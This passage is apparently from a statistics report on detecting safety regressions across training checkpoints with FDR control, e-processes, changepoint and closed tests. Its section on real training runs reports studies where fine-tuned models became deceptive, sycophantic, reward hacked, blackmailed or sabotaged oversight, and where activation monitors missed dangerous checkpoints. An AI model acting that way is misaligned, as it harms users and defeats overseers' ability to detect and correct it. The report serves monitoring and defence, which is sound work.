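SHEREF also has a boosted version, which uses larger e-values, for data that are independent over time and positively dependent across streams. In a simulation with 100 active streams at each of 30 time points and a 5% FDR target, basic SHEREF had an FDR of at most 0.5% at any time point, and the boosted version reached 4.5%. Boosting reduced the average number of misses from 547 to 311, where a miss is one changed stream left off the list at one time point.

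Metrics can also recover after a regression, but a CUSUM without an upper limit is slow to stop flagging them. In an example by Gandy and Lau, a stream is abnormal from time 20 to time 60. A CUSUM with an upper limit flags it from 33 to 66, while one without a limit flags it until 86. Du and Wen (2023), in *False discovery rate approach to dynamic change detection*, note that how to choose the upper limit in practice is unsolved. They instead look for a rise within a sliding window and subtract a penalty if the window also contains a fall. For a safety battery, this would help separate metrics that are still bad from those that later training has repaired.

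The developer can also collect data sequentially within a single checkpoint. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) extends BH to streams that are either normal or abnormal from the start. When comparing two saved checkpoints, a developer could send prompts in batches and stop testing each metric as soon as its result is clear. This would require fewer responses, but the method does not test for a changepoint.

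### Control at any stopping time

Ordinary FDR control at every stopping time requires e-processes. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever monitoring stops, if there is no change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH applied to e-processes controls the FDR at any stopping time that depends on the data.

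Dandapanthula and Ramdas build e-processes by giving each possible starting checkpoint j a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. They suggest 1/(j(j + 1)), which covers runs of any length. In the running example, the product that starts at checkpoint j must then reach about 2,000·j(j + 1)/r.

| Method | Evidence needed at rank r | Limit on the FDR |
|---|---|---|
| SHEREF | 2,000t/r at checkpoint t | 5% at any checkpoint fixed in advance |
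| e-d-BH | 120,000/r | 5% at any stopping time within 60 checkpoints |
| e-BH on e-processes | about 60,000/r for a change starting at checkpoint 5, 3.4 million/r for one starting at 41 | 5% at any stopping time, however long the run |

For the regression that starts at checkpoint 41, the e-process needs about 4.5 more checkpoints of evidence than e-d-BH. Halme and Koivunen describe the same problem in CUSUM methods that control the FDR indefinitely. The thresholds in these methods rise with time, so late changes can take a long time to detect.

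A run of known length can avoid this drawback. If all 60 possible starting points get a weight of 1/60, the e-process rule is practically identical to e-d-BH with a 5% budget. The only difference is an extra 60 − t in each metric's evidence, which is negligible next to 120,000. The conflict between a finite ARL and FDR control therefore matters mainly for monitoring with no planned end, such as during continual training or after a model is deployed.

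These limits apply to the current list. A metric can drop off the list when its own evidence falls, or when another metric's evidence falls and raises the threshold this metric must meet. Keeping every metric that was ever on the list can push the FDR above its limit. In *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) simulated two dependent e-processes and applied e-BH to the highest value each had reached. The FDR was about 1.08 times its nominal level.

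Their remedy is to shrink the running maximum E with a function such as √E − 1 or (E − 1 − log E)/(log E)². For the top-ranked metric in the running example, E would have to reach about 4 million with the first function, or 320,000 with the second, to meet the e-process threshold of 2,000. A regressed metric would need roughly 10 or 7 more checkpoints, respectively. They call the loss of power an important drawback.

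In a run of fixed length, the developer can permanently keep the flags from e-d-Bonferroni without a stricter threshold. Over 60 checkpoints, the e-detector for an unchanged metric reaches 120,000 with probability at most 60/120,000, or 0.05%, so the chance that this happens for any of 100 metrics is at most 5%. The developer should treat flags raised only by e-d-BH as provisional until it acts on them or retests the metrics.

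### Rules that rely on a prior

Bayesian rules calculate the probability that each metric has already changed, which requires a prior distribution for the changepoints. The rule by Lu and colleagues used in the comparison flags as many metrics as possible while keeping the average probability that a flagged metric is unchanged at or below 5%. Their framework stops monitoring a metric once it is flagged.

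In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, the prior gave each stream a 50% chance of changing at some point, after 100 observations on average. When the data followed this prior, the rule by Lu and colleagues had an FDR of 3.8% and raised its first alarm 26 observations after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. When no stream changed, Lu and colleagues' rule raised a false alarm in 94.9% of runs. Because the prior had about half of the streams changing, moderate evidence was enough for the rule to flag one.

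Chen, Zhang and Poor's rule used the same prior but raised a false alarm in only 2.9% of unchanged runs. To put a single stream on the list, it requires at most a 0.05% probability that the stream is unchanged, instead of 5%. Its delay still depends on the prior. With 50 changed streams, the delay rose from 27 observations for a change at observation 101 to 33 for a change at observation 251, because the prior assigns late changes a lower probability.

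A reliable prior, like a threshold based on healthy reference runs, requires many comparable runs, which the developer of a large new model rarely has.

### The matching global alarm

E-detectors also provide a global test for a developer who only wants an alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas add up the e-detectors of all metrics and raise an alarm when the total reaches m/α, which is 120,000 in the running example. The probability that the alarm comes before any metric has changed is at most α times the expected stopping time, so the ARL is again at least 1,200 checkpoints.

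The summed alarm goes off no later than the first flag from either e-d-Bonferroni or e-d-BH. If e-d-Bonferroni flags a metric, that metric's e-detector is above 120,000, so the total is too. If e-d-BH flags r metrics, each has an e-detector of at least 120,000/r, so together they add up to at least 120,000.

The global test can't raise an alarm much earlier than e-d-BH, though. If no rank meets its threshold, the largest e-detector is below 120,000, the second largest is below 60,000, and so on. The total is then below 120,000 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 5.19 times the alarm threshold. A regressed metric's e-detector grows by that factor in about 2.2 checkpoints, and the global test's lead would usually be smaller. Compared with this global test, per-metric testing is only slightly slower, and it also flags specific metrics.

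The faster global methods in the earlier simulations combine evidence differently. Sum-CUSUM adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the evidence. If three metrics each have evidence of 50, the sum is 150 and the product is 125,000. Multiplying gives a large total when many metrics have moderate evidence, but it overstates that total if the metrics share noise. Adding the e-detectors is safe under any correlation, but it loses most of the benefit of pooling.

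### Errors across a series of runs

So far we have treated each training run as one family, meaning a set of tests that share an error budget. The family should include every metric at every checkpoint, because any of these tests can trigger a halt. But a team that trains 20 healthy models, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a fresh error budget adds another chance of a false alarm.

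If the number of runs is known, the developer can spread a single 5% budget over all of them. With 20 runs of 60 checkpoints, the e-d-BH threshold rises to 2.4 million/r, which delays detection in the running example by about four checkpoints. That is a long delay to accept if a false alarm takes only a day to investigate.

Online FDR methods are more lenient and don't require knowing the number of runs. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes a setting where hypotheses arrive one at a time and the analyst decides on each using the evidence against it and the earlier decisions. Here each hypothesis would be that nothing regressed in a particular run, so the method limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged runs. In the earlier example with ten bad runs out of 100, a separate 5% false-alarm limit for each run left that share at about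 31%.

*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) introduced two such methods, LOND and LORD. LOND starts with a series of small significance levels that add up to the total budget, then multiplies each new run's level by one plus the number of earlier runs that raised an alarm. An older method, alpha-investing, controls only a modified FDR, defined as the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries.

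Suppose the developer gives run i a starting level of 0.05/(i(i + 1)). With no earlier alarms, the level is 2.5% for the first run, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. If three of the first nine runs had alarms, the tenth run's level is four times as high, at 0.18%. The regression in the running example would then take about four more checkpoints to detect than with a fresh 5% budget, or about six more if there had been no alarms. A team with a good safety record would therefore detect its next regression later than a team with many past alarms.

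*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) gives recent decisions more weight than old ones, which suits a team whose models and methods keep changing.

Training runs are often not independent. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proves FDR control for a broad class of rules, provided that the p-values of true null hypotheses are independent of the others. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model and use the same prompts can break this condition. If the developer sets one metric's baseline too low, every healthy run can trigger the same false alarm, and each false alarm loosens the threshold for the next test.

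## How many safety metrics move in real training runs

In the running example, three metrics out of 100 regress. Some real training runs are similar, but in others nearly every tracked behaviour gets worse. Most examples of these broad regressions come from experiments designed to make a model misbehave, so they are weak evidence of how often broad regressions happen in ordinary training.

### Fine-tuning that worsens many behaviours at once

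The best-documented broad regression is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 such datasets, for 104 models in total. It measured eight behaviours before and after fine-tuning, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each behaviour had about 400 test items, and the models answered each free-form prompt ten times.

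Some behaviours were already common before fine-tuning, so the study expresses each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The table counts a behaviour as worse if its average Δ over the datasets has a 95% interval entirely above zero.

| Model | Behaviours that got worse, out of 8 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B | 8 | none |
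| Gemma-3-4B | 7 | sycophancy |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6 | hallucination, CBRN |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | all eight |

These counts may overstate how broad a typical regression is, because a few datasets can raise a behaviour's average. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs, since each combination of model and dataset ran only once. Still, every model that changed at all got worse on at least six metrics, more than the two at which the sum of squares becomes more powerful than Bonferroni in a battery of eight independent metrics.

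The behaviours also tended to rise by related amounts. After removing the differences between datasets, Domingues and colleagues found that a single shared axis explained 77.5% of the variation in the eight shifts. The second axis, mainly deception, explained 9.8%, and the third, mainly CBRN, explained 4.1%. The effective number of dimensions, calculated as one over the sum of the squared shares, is 1.63, on a scale from one if the behaviours moved together perfectly to eight if they varied independently.

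A common cause inside the model could explain this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) identifies a direction in GPT-4o's activations that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Amplifying this direction made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Metrics for the same behaviour also move together. The benchmark's eight behaviours consist of 33 smaller test sets, and all of them got worse on average except a sycophancy test that asks the model "Are you sure?" after it answers. A regression in one behaviour can therefore shift many metrics in a large battery. If 100 metrics were spread evenly across eight behaviours, it would shift about 12, well above the break-even point of five.

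Many of these shifts are so large that the choice of test hardly matters once fine-tuning is complete. In Qwen3-32B, the rate of dangerous content rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points, from 5.3% to 13.6%. With 200 prompts and a known baseline, that increase is about five standard errors at a single checkpoint, which would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction over 100 metrics. Pooling would help mainly when the shifts are just beginning and each is still small.

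CBRN moved least on average, although it is among the most severe categories. In Gemma-3-12B its rate rose from 5.4% to 8.6%, an increase of about two standard errors for one checkpoint tested with 200 prompts. CBRN could easily be missing from an early list of regressed metrics, so a developer who sees several other behaviours getting worse should also retest it.

### Misalignment after learned cheating

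Reinforcement learning can cause a similar spread. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which rewarded the model for cheating (reward hacking). They tracked ten misalignment scores over 24 training steps. Eight came from a judge's ratings of conversations in 101 scenarios, and the other two measured how often the model blackmailed someone or framed a colleague, in 100 samples each. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, and most of the ten scores ended higher than in runs that never learned to cheat.

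"Most of ten" overstates how broadly the metrics moved. The eight conversation scores come from the same transcripts and the same judge, and some, such as "concerning" and "needs attention", overlap by definition. Jose and Stastny also selected those eight from 38 available scores partly because the eight differed between models. A developer's full set of scores would include many that barely move.

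The experiment also gives a real example of a pooled score reaching a significance level that no individual score could. In a second condition, the model first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The documents were meant to stop the cheating from spreading into wider misalignment, but these models became more misaligned than the others, with higher averages on all ten scores. Four runs used the documents and five did not. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the average of the ten scores reached the smallest p-value possible from shuffling whole runs, which is 1/126, or about 0.008.

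A Bonferroni correction for ten scores requires a p-value of 0.005, so no individual score could have passed, however large its shift. BH could have flagged two scores if both had the smallest possible p-value, because its second threshold is 0.01. These limits depend on the number of runs, so more prompts would not have changed them.

A broad regression can also start later than the change in the skill being trained. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models fine-tuned on insecure code had acquired, on average, 93% of the new skill before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected combinations of model and random seed, stopping at an earlier checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. A global test that includes capability scores would probably trigger when the skill improves, before safety regresses.

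### Regressions confined to a few metrics

When OpenAI's models learned to reward hack on real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. They also found that fine-tuning on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

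The experiments by Jose and Stastny include two cases of narrow change. Before any reinforcement learning, the synthetic documents raised the blackmail score but not the others. If one score out of ten rises by 30 percentage points, the average rises by three, so testing each score separately would suit this case better than testing the average. In the other case, a prompt during training told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never did. In a battery that combined a cheating metric with these ten scores, only the cheating metric would shift by much.

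Released models can also have narrow regressions, like the few minor ones that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 5. Sometimes the regressed behaviour isn't in the battery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later said that its offline evaluations and user tests had looked good, but that none of its release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Neither a multiple-testing correction nor a pooled statistic can detect a shift in a behaviour that nobody measures. A broad battery might pick up side effects in related metrics, but a narrow regression may have none.

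### Total movement or a profile of changes

None of the training studies described here runs a local and a global changepoint test on the same checkpoints. The closest comparison is in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, which tests whether a model's internal activations can be used to identify dangerous checkpoints. Its monitor measures how far the activations have moved along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements.

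A checkpoint counts as dangerous if the measured rate of misaligned answers is above 6%, which means at least five out of 72 when all 72 can be scored. The study tested four model families on three datasets new to the monitor, with 117 checkpoints per family. The table compares the seven-trait profile with a predictor that uses only the total size of the activation change.

| Model | Dangerous checkpoints missed, seven traits | Missed, total size only | False alarms, seven traits | False alarms, total size only |
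|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0 | 27 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 4 of 217 | 52 of 217 | 5 of 251 | 5 of 251 |

With the same number of false alarms, the total missed 13 times as many dangerous checkpoints as the profile, because harmless training also moves the activations. In another experiment, the models trained on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Harmless training moved LLaMA's seven-trait profile 72% as far as dangerous training did, but left the rate of misaligned answers below 0.5%.

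A sum of squares has the same weakness because it ignores direction. The comparison is only indirect evidence about changepoint tests, because the predictors learned from labelled runs which profiles are dangerous and used activations instead of safety scores. Their performance also depended on training conditions. When all the models' weights could change, instead of a small set of added ones, the seven-trait monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A version calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a version recalibrated on that model missed nine.

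A single number can work well if it measures movement in a harmful direction. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute a score by comparing the change in a model's weights with the changes caused by purely harmful and purely harmless training. Across 760 checkpoints from four model families, the score's rank correlations with the share of harmful training examples were 0.986 to 0.992. The score also distinguished models trained to comply with harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same requests, with an accuracy of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the size of the weight change. The score doesn't show which behaviours have changed.

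Summary scores based on behaviour can also miss changes in individual behaviours. Researchers often measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions and report one rate. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate tracked the average size of the eight behaviour shifts fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But averaged over the eight models, the rate was 0.00 after training on insecure code, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the Δ scale. It was also 0.00 after training on wrong mathematics, where deception had risen by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

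This evidence suggests that a pooled alarm should leave out capability scores and safety improvements. Both broad and narrow regressions occur, so neither pooling nor separate testing is better for every run.

### Noise that many metrics share

How much pooling helps also depends on how the metrics' random errors are correlated. If two metrics use the same prompts or transcripts, an odd answer can affect both. A grader that scores many metrics can make the same mistake in all of them. A quirk of one checkpoint, such as giving slightly longer answers than its neighbours, might also raise many unsafe counts at once.

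A small shared swing is enough to produce a substantial correlation. With 200 prompts and an unsafe rate of 5%, a metric's own sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose each checkpoint also has a random swing, common to all metrics, with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between any two metrics is the shared variance divided by the total variance:

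1² / (1² + 1.54²) ≈ 0.30

Adding prompts reduces only the sampling noise. With 2,000 prompts per metric, sampling noise falls to about 0.5 points and the correlation between metrics rises to about 0.81. Each score is more precise, but averaging over metrics removes little of the remaining noise, because most of it is common to all of them. Scoring more checkpoints, or repeating the run with other random seeds, reduces both kinds of noise, as long as the shared swings are independent across checkpoints or runs.

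This weakens the case for pooling when a regression is broad. Suppose all eight metrics in a battery get worse by the same amount, and the developer wants an 80% chance of an alarm from a one-sided 5% test. The table shows how far each metric must shift, in standard errors, to give that chance.

| Correlation between metrics | Plain sum of the gaps | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
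| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.94 |

The plain sum can detect shifts 45% smaller than Bonferroni can when the metrics are independent, but only 20% smaller when their correlation is 0.3, even with a threshold adjusted for the correlation.

The correlation that matters here is between the metrics' random errors, which can differ from the correlation between real regressions. The shared axis found by Domingues and colleagues mainly describes how real shifts vary between models, so it cannot be used to estimate the error correlation. For that estimate, the developer needs repeated measurements from healthy training. In the study by Jose and Stastny, five runs of the same kind ended with average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny warn that error bars based only on the test samples can understate this variation between runs.

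### Telling a new grader from a worse model

Changing the grader is an extreme case of shared error. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. Suppose its provider updates it after checkpoint 40, and it now wrongly flags 4.5% of safe responses. For a metric with a true unsafe rate of 5%, the measured rate rises from 6.9% to 8.3%, although the model hasn't changed.

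By checkpoint 60, each of the 100 metrics has an expected gap of about 2.9 standard errors. If their errors are independent and the date of the change is known, one-sided BH tests at the 5% level flag about 89 metrics. The global test's sum of squares rises by about 850, compared with a typical chance variation of 14. Both tests correctly detect a change in the measured rates, but neither shows whether the new grader or a broad regression caused it.

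Re-scoring an old checkpoint separates the two explanations. The developer runs the current grader on the 20,000 stored responses from checkpoint 40. The responses haven't changed, so any systematic difference in the scores must come from the grader. In this example, the current grader would flag about 285 more responses than before. That is only about three per metric, which would be hard to notice in one metric but is obvious in the total, so pooling is the right approach for this check.

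If the grader did change, the developer can re-score all 40 earlier checkpoints and repeat the changepoint tests with one grader throughout. That takes 800,000 new judgements but no new responses from the model. Re-scoring won't reveal an accidental change to the prompts, the system prompt or the sampling temperature, so the developer has to check for those by running the old checkpoint again under the current set-up. If its new scores are also worse, the cause is in the measurement.

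A control metric can give an earlier warning. The simplest is the average score on a fixed set of stored responses, which the grader scores again at every checkpoint, mixed in with the new ones. The model can't affect this metric, so a jump in it suggests that the grader has changed.

Controlling for the training itself takes more compute. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second version of each model on good answers, nearly always to the same prompts. The average Δ was −0.023 in these control models and 0.233 in the misaligned ones, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain most of the regression. But the control models' deception score improved by 0.114 on average, which a two-sided test could count as a change.

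If a grader has always been harsher on some style of answer and the model adopts that style during training, none of these checks will detect the problem. A second grader from another developer can help. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed some individual labels but left all 36 final checkpoints on the same side of the danger threshold. A regression of two percentage points might disappear with a different grader.

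Two graders can also be unreliable on the same categories. The two used by Domingues and colleagues agreed well with each other, at a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Against human labels, both scored only 0.30 on CBRN, and they scored 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. These comparisons with human labels are rough estimates, each based on about 20 responses. For these two categories, a developer should have people check a sample of responses from before and after the suspected change before deciding whether the model itself changed.

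## Raising one alarm first and listing metrics afterwards

A global test can detect shifts too small for per-metric tests to flag any metric, so a developer may want a global test to raise the alarm and per-metric tests to identify which metrics regressed. The several ways to combine them differ in which errors they control and which regressions they miss.

### Running BH only after a global test rejects

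In the simplest design, the developer first runs a global test on the whole battery and applies BH only if that test rejects. Ronald Fisher gave similar advice in 1935, and *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2025) describes the practice as routine in clinical journals.

A gate can't raise the overall FDR, because it only replaces some of BH's lists with empty ones, whose false share counts as zero. It can't add detections either, and a badly chosen gate removes many real ones. Suppose one metric out of 100 shifts by 4 standard errors, the date of the shift is known, and both tests are two-sided at the 5% level. BH alone flags the metric in about 70% of runs. With a sum-of-squares gate, that falls to about 26%, because the shift is usually too small to stand out from the noise in the other 99 metrics.

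Some gates never block or delay a per-metric flag. The Simes test rejects exactly when BH flags at least one metric, and the summed e-detector of Dandapanthula and Ramdas never raises an alarm later than the first flag from e-d-BH. For the same reason, these gates don't remove any false flags.

Per-metric tests still need a correction for multiple testing when they run only after a global test raises an alarm. If three of 100 metrics regress and trigger the alarm, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would falsely flag nearly five of the 97 unchanged metrics on average.

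### False discoveries among the runs that raised an alarm

A developer who reads the list only after an alarm may want a low FDR among the runs that raised one, but the gate does not provide this. If 100 independent metrics are all unchanged, the sum-of-squares gate opens in 5% of runs, and BH then flags at least one metric in about a fifth of them. The FDR is therefore about 1% across all runs but about 20% among those that raised an alarm. A large gap in one metric makes the gate more likely to open, so the runs that pass contain more large gaps than usual.

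McGough and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of 100 researchers who study data with no real effects. Five of them reject the global null, and four of those five then reject a particular hypothesis. The family-wise error rate is 5%, but the error rate for that hypothesis among researchers who rejected the global null is 80%.

One remedy is to calculate each p-value conditional on the gate having opened, as Heller, Meir and Chatterjee (2017) do in *Post-selection estimation and testing following aggregated association tests*. Suppose the gate opens when the squared gaps add up to at least 124.3, and 99 of the 100 metrics contribute 112.3. The gate then opens only if the last metric's gap exceeds √12, or about 3.46, in either direction. If that gap is 4, the ordinary p-value is 0.00006. But about 12% of chance gaps above 3.46 are also above 4, so the conditional p-value is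 0.12. If the other 99 metrics had been enough to open the gate by themselves, the p-value would not need correcting.

This correction is harsh when a single metric is responsible for a run passing the gate. Heller and colleagues therefore also calculate the probability that an unchanged run that passes the gate would show such a large gap in that metric, which is about 0.0004 here. Their hybrid p-value is twice the smaller of this probability and the corrected p-value, or about 0.0007. That is slightly above BH's first threshold of 0.0005, while the ordinary p-value was well below it.

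In simulations with 50 genetic variants, BH on ordinary p-values exceeded its nominal FDR after the gate in every setting. When McGough and colleagues re-analysed a published comparison of age groups, the correction raised the p-value for one difference in depression scores from 0.003 to 0.118. They also show that the method of Heller and colleagues can fail in small samples if the noise level is estimated from the same data, which would be a problem for a short training run.

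No correction works for every rule for raising the alarm. Benjamini and Bogomolov (2011), in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses*, point out that if the alarm is raised only when the list of metrics is not empty, every list reported for an unchanged run contains only false discoveries. A developer who has saved the checkpoints can avoid the problem by testing them again with fresh data.

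### Running two tests in parallel

The developer can instead run both tests, each at half the error level, and raise an alarm if either rejects, as in the earlier worked cases. That way, neither test has to reject before the other can raise an alarm.

The thresholds rise only slightly. With 100 independent metrics, a known date and two-sided tests, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 3.48 to 3.66 standard errors and the sum-of-squares threshold from 124.3 to 129.6. To keep an 80% chance of detection, a single shift must be about 4% larger with Bonferroni, and each shift must be about 7% larger with the sum of squares.

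If the developer uses BH at 2.5% for the sparse half, the same analysis also produces a list of flagged metrics. At the end of the running example, the chance that a regressed metric meets the first threshold falls from 89% to 85%. The two tests sometimes raise the same false alarm, so their combined false alarm rate is about 4.6% rather than 5%. The developer can recover the difference by shuffling whole checkpoints and calibrating the smaller of the two p-values.

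A statistic that adapts to sparsity doesn't need a split budget. The next table compares Xie and Siegmund's mixture with a parallel pair, using their thresholds for about 5,000 observations between false alarms. Like the earlier table for single tests, it shows the gap each regressed metric needs if the regressed metrics have no noise and the others contribute their average.

| Regressed metrics out of 100 | Largest gap and sum of squares in parallel | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 |
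|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pair does better with one regressed metric or with many, but the mixture does better with three, where neither member of the pair is at its best. The mixture is therefore the better alarm for a developer who expects a few regressions, though the developer still needs BH to identify which metrics regressed.

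The merging method in *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* ranks possible merges instead of testing them, so it doesn't split a budget at each step either. It suits runs in which one changepoint affects many metrics and another affects only a few. The developer still needs a threshold at the end to decide which candidate changepoints to keep.

### Closed testing

A global test of the whole battery can only show that something changed. Closed testing gets more information by applying a global test to every possible group of metrics, including single metrics. It rejects a group only if the test rejects that group and every larger group that contains it.

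Suppose four metrics, A to D, have p-values of 0.026, 0.028, 0.031 and 0.40. The table applies the Simes test to each group at the 5% level. The numbers follow the pattern of an example in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2016).

| Group | Simes p-value | Result of closed testing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.041 | rejected |
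| A, B, C | 0.031 | rejected |
| A, B, D | 0.042 | rejected |
| A, C, D | 0.047 | rejected |
| B, C, D | 0.047 | rejected |
| A, B | 0.028 | rejected |
| A, C | 0.031 | rejected |
| B, C | 0.031 | rejected |
| A, D | 0.052 | not rejected |
| B, D | 0.056 | not rejected |
| C, D | 0.062 | not rejected |
| A | 0.026 | not rejected, because of A, D |
| B | 0.028 | not rejected, because of B, D |
| C | 0.031 | not rejected, because of C, D |
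| D | 0.40 | not rejected |

Closed testing rejects every pair from A, B and C but no single metric, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at least two of the three changed, without knowing which two. In general, the lower bound for a group is its size minus the size of its largest subgroup that closed testing does not reject. Bonferroni would flag nothing here, and BH would flag A, B and C.

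In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2011) prove that these bounds hold for all groups at once. The truly unchanged metrics form one of the tested groups, and the global test wrongly rejects that group in at most 5% of runs. In all other runs, closed testing can't reject any subset of that group, so every bound is correct.

The developer can therefore choose a group after seeing the data. If A and B are the severe metrics, the developer can conclude that at least one of them changed. An FDR list doesn't allow this choice, because the FDR among the selected entries can exceed the nominal level. Closed testing can also list the metrics it rejects individually, with FWER control over that list.

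With 100 metrics there are about 10³⁰ groups, but Simes tests allow a shortcut. Let h be the size of the largest group that closed testing does not reject. The lower bound for a chosen group is

max over u of 1 − u + (number of metrics in the group with h·p ≤ u·α),

where u runs from 1 to the size of the group. In the example, h is 2. With u = 2, the doubled p-values of A, B and C are all below 0.10, so the bound is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. Goeman and colleagues also show that closed testing with Simes tests finds something exactly when BH does, and that metrics outside the BH list never raise a bound. It therefore provides a different guarantee for the same alarm.

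A global test that is more powerful against dense changes can improve the count of changed metrics. In the earlier case where twenty metrics shift by 1.5, BH and Bonferroni identify very few of them. If the developer uses the sum of squares to test every group, a typical run would show that at least three metrics changed, because the test still rejects after the developer removes the two largest squares. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) notes that more powerful global tests help establish how many effects are real but don't always help identify them.

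### Closed testing for the false discovery rate

Classical closed testing limits the probability of an error, whereas the FDR is an average. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, extend the idea by giving every group an e-value against the hypothesis that the whole group is unchanged. A list is valid if, for every group,

e-value of the group ≥ (share of the list that belongs to the group) / α.

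This must also hold for the group of all unchanged metrics. The share of unchanged metrics on the list is then at most α times that group's e-value. That e-value averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. Xu and colleagues prove that every procedure that controls the FDR has this form.

The closed version of e-BH can flag more metrics than e-BH itself. Suppose two metrics have e-values of 100 and 15, and α is 5%. The e-BH procedure needs one e-value of at least 40 or two of at least 20, so it flags only the first metric. To flag both, the closed version needs their average e-value to be at least 20 and, because each metric is half of the list, each e-value to be at least 10. The average is 57.5, so it flags both, regardless of how the metrics depend on each other. At a review date fixed in advance, a developer could apply the closed version to SHEREF's e-values.

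Xu and colleagues also improve the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. On one dataset with 34 hypotheses, their version flags eight at the 5% level, up from six.

*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) does the same for BH. Its procedure, closed BH, controls the FDR under the same positive dependence as BH and never flags fewer metrics. In one dataset with 4,289 hypotheses, it flags 801 instead of 767. It hardly helps when few metrics change, because lists shorter than the square root of the number of metrics gain almost nothing. With fewer than ten flags among 100 metrics, the gain is at most what BH would get from dividing α by 99 instead of 100. Closed BH also never raises an alarm when BH doesn't, so it is useful mainly for naming more metrics after a broad regression.

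### Pooling within a harm category

A regression may affect only one kind of behaviour. Suppose 100 metrics form ten harm categories of ten, and every metric in one category shifts by 1.5 standard errors. If the date of the shift is known and the tests are two-sided at 5%, Bonferroni on the separate metrics raises an alarm 25% of the time, and a sum of squares over all 100 metrics does so 44% of the time. A sum of squares within each category, tested at 0.5% to allow for ten categories, flags the affected category 74% of the time. If the developer instead averages the gaps in each category and tests only for increases, this rises to 98%.

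The choice of test within a category matters. *Many Phenotypes without Many False Discoveries* (2015) gives each family of hypotheses a Simes p-value, controls the FDR over the families and then tests within the selected ones. The Simes test suits a category with one or two large shifts. It helps little with ten small shifts, because the smallest p-value in the category must still reach 0.0005, as in the full list, unless several others are also small.

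Grouping makes isolated regressions harder to find. If a single metric in a category shifts by 4.5, the sum of squares flags that category about 66% of the time, whereas a Bonferroni test on the metric itself detects the shift 85% of the time.

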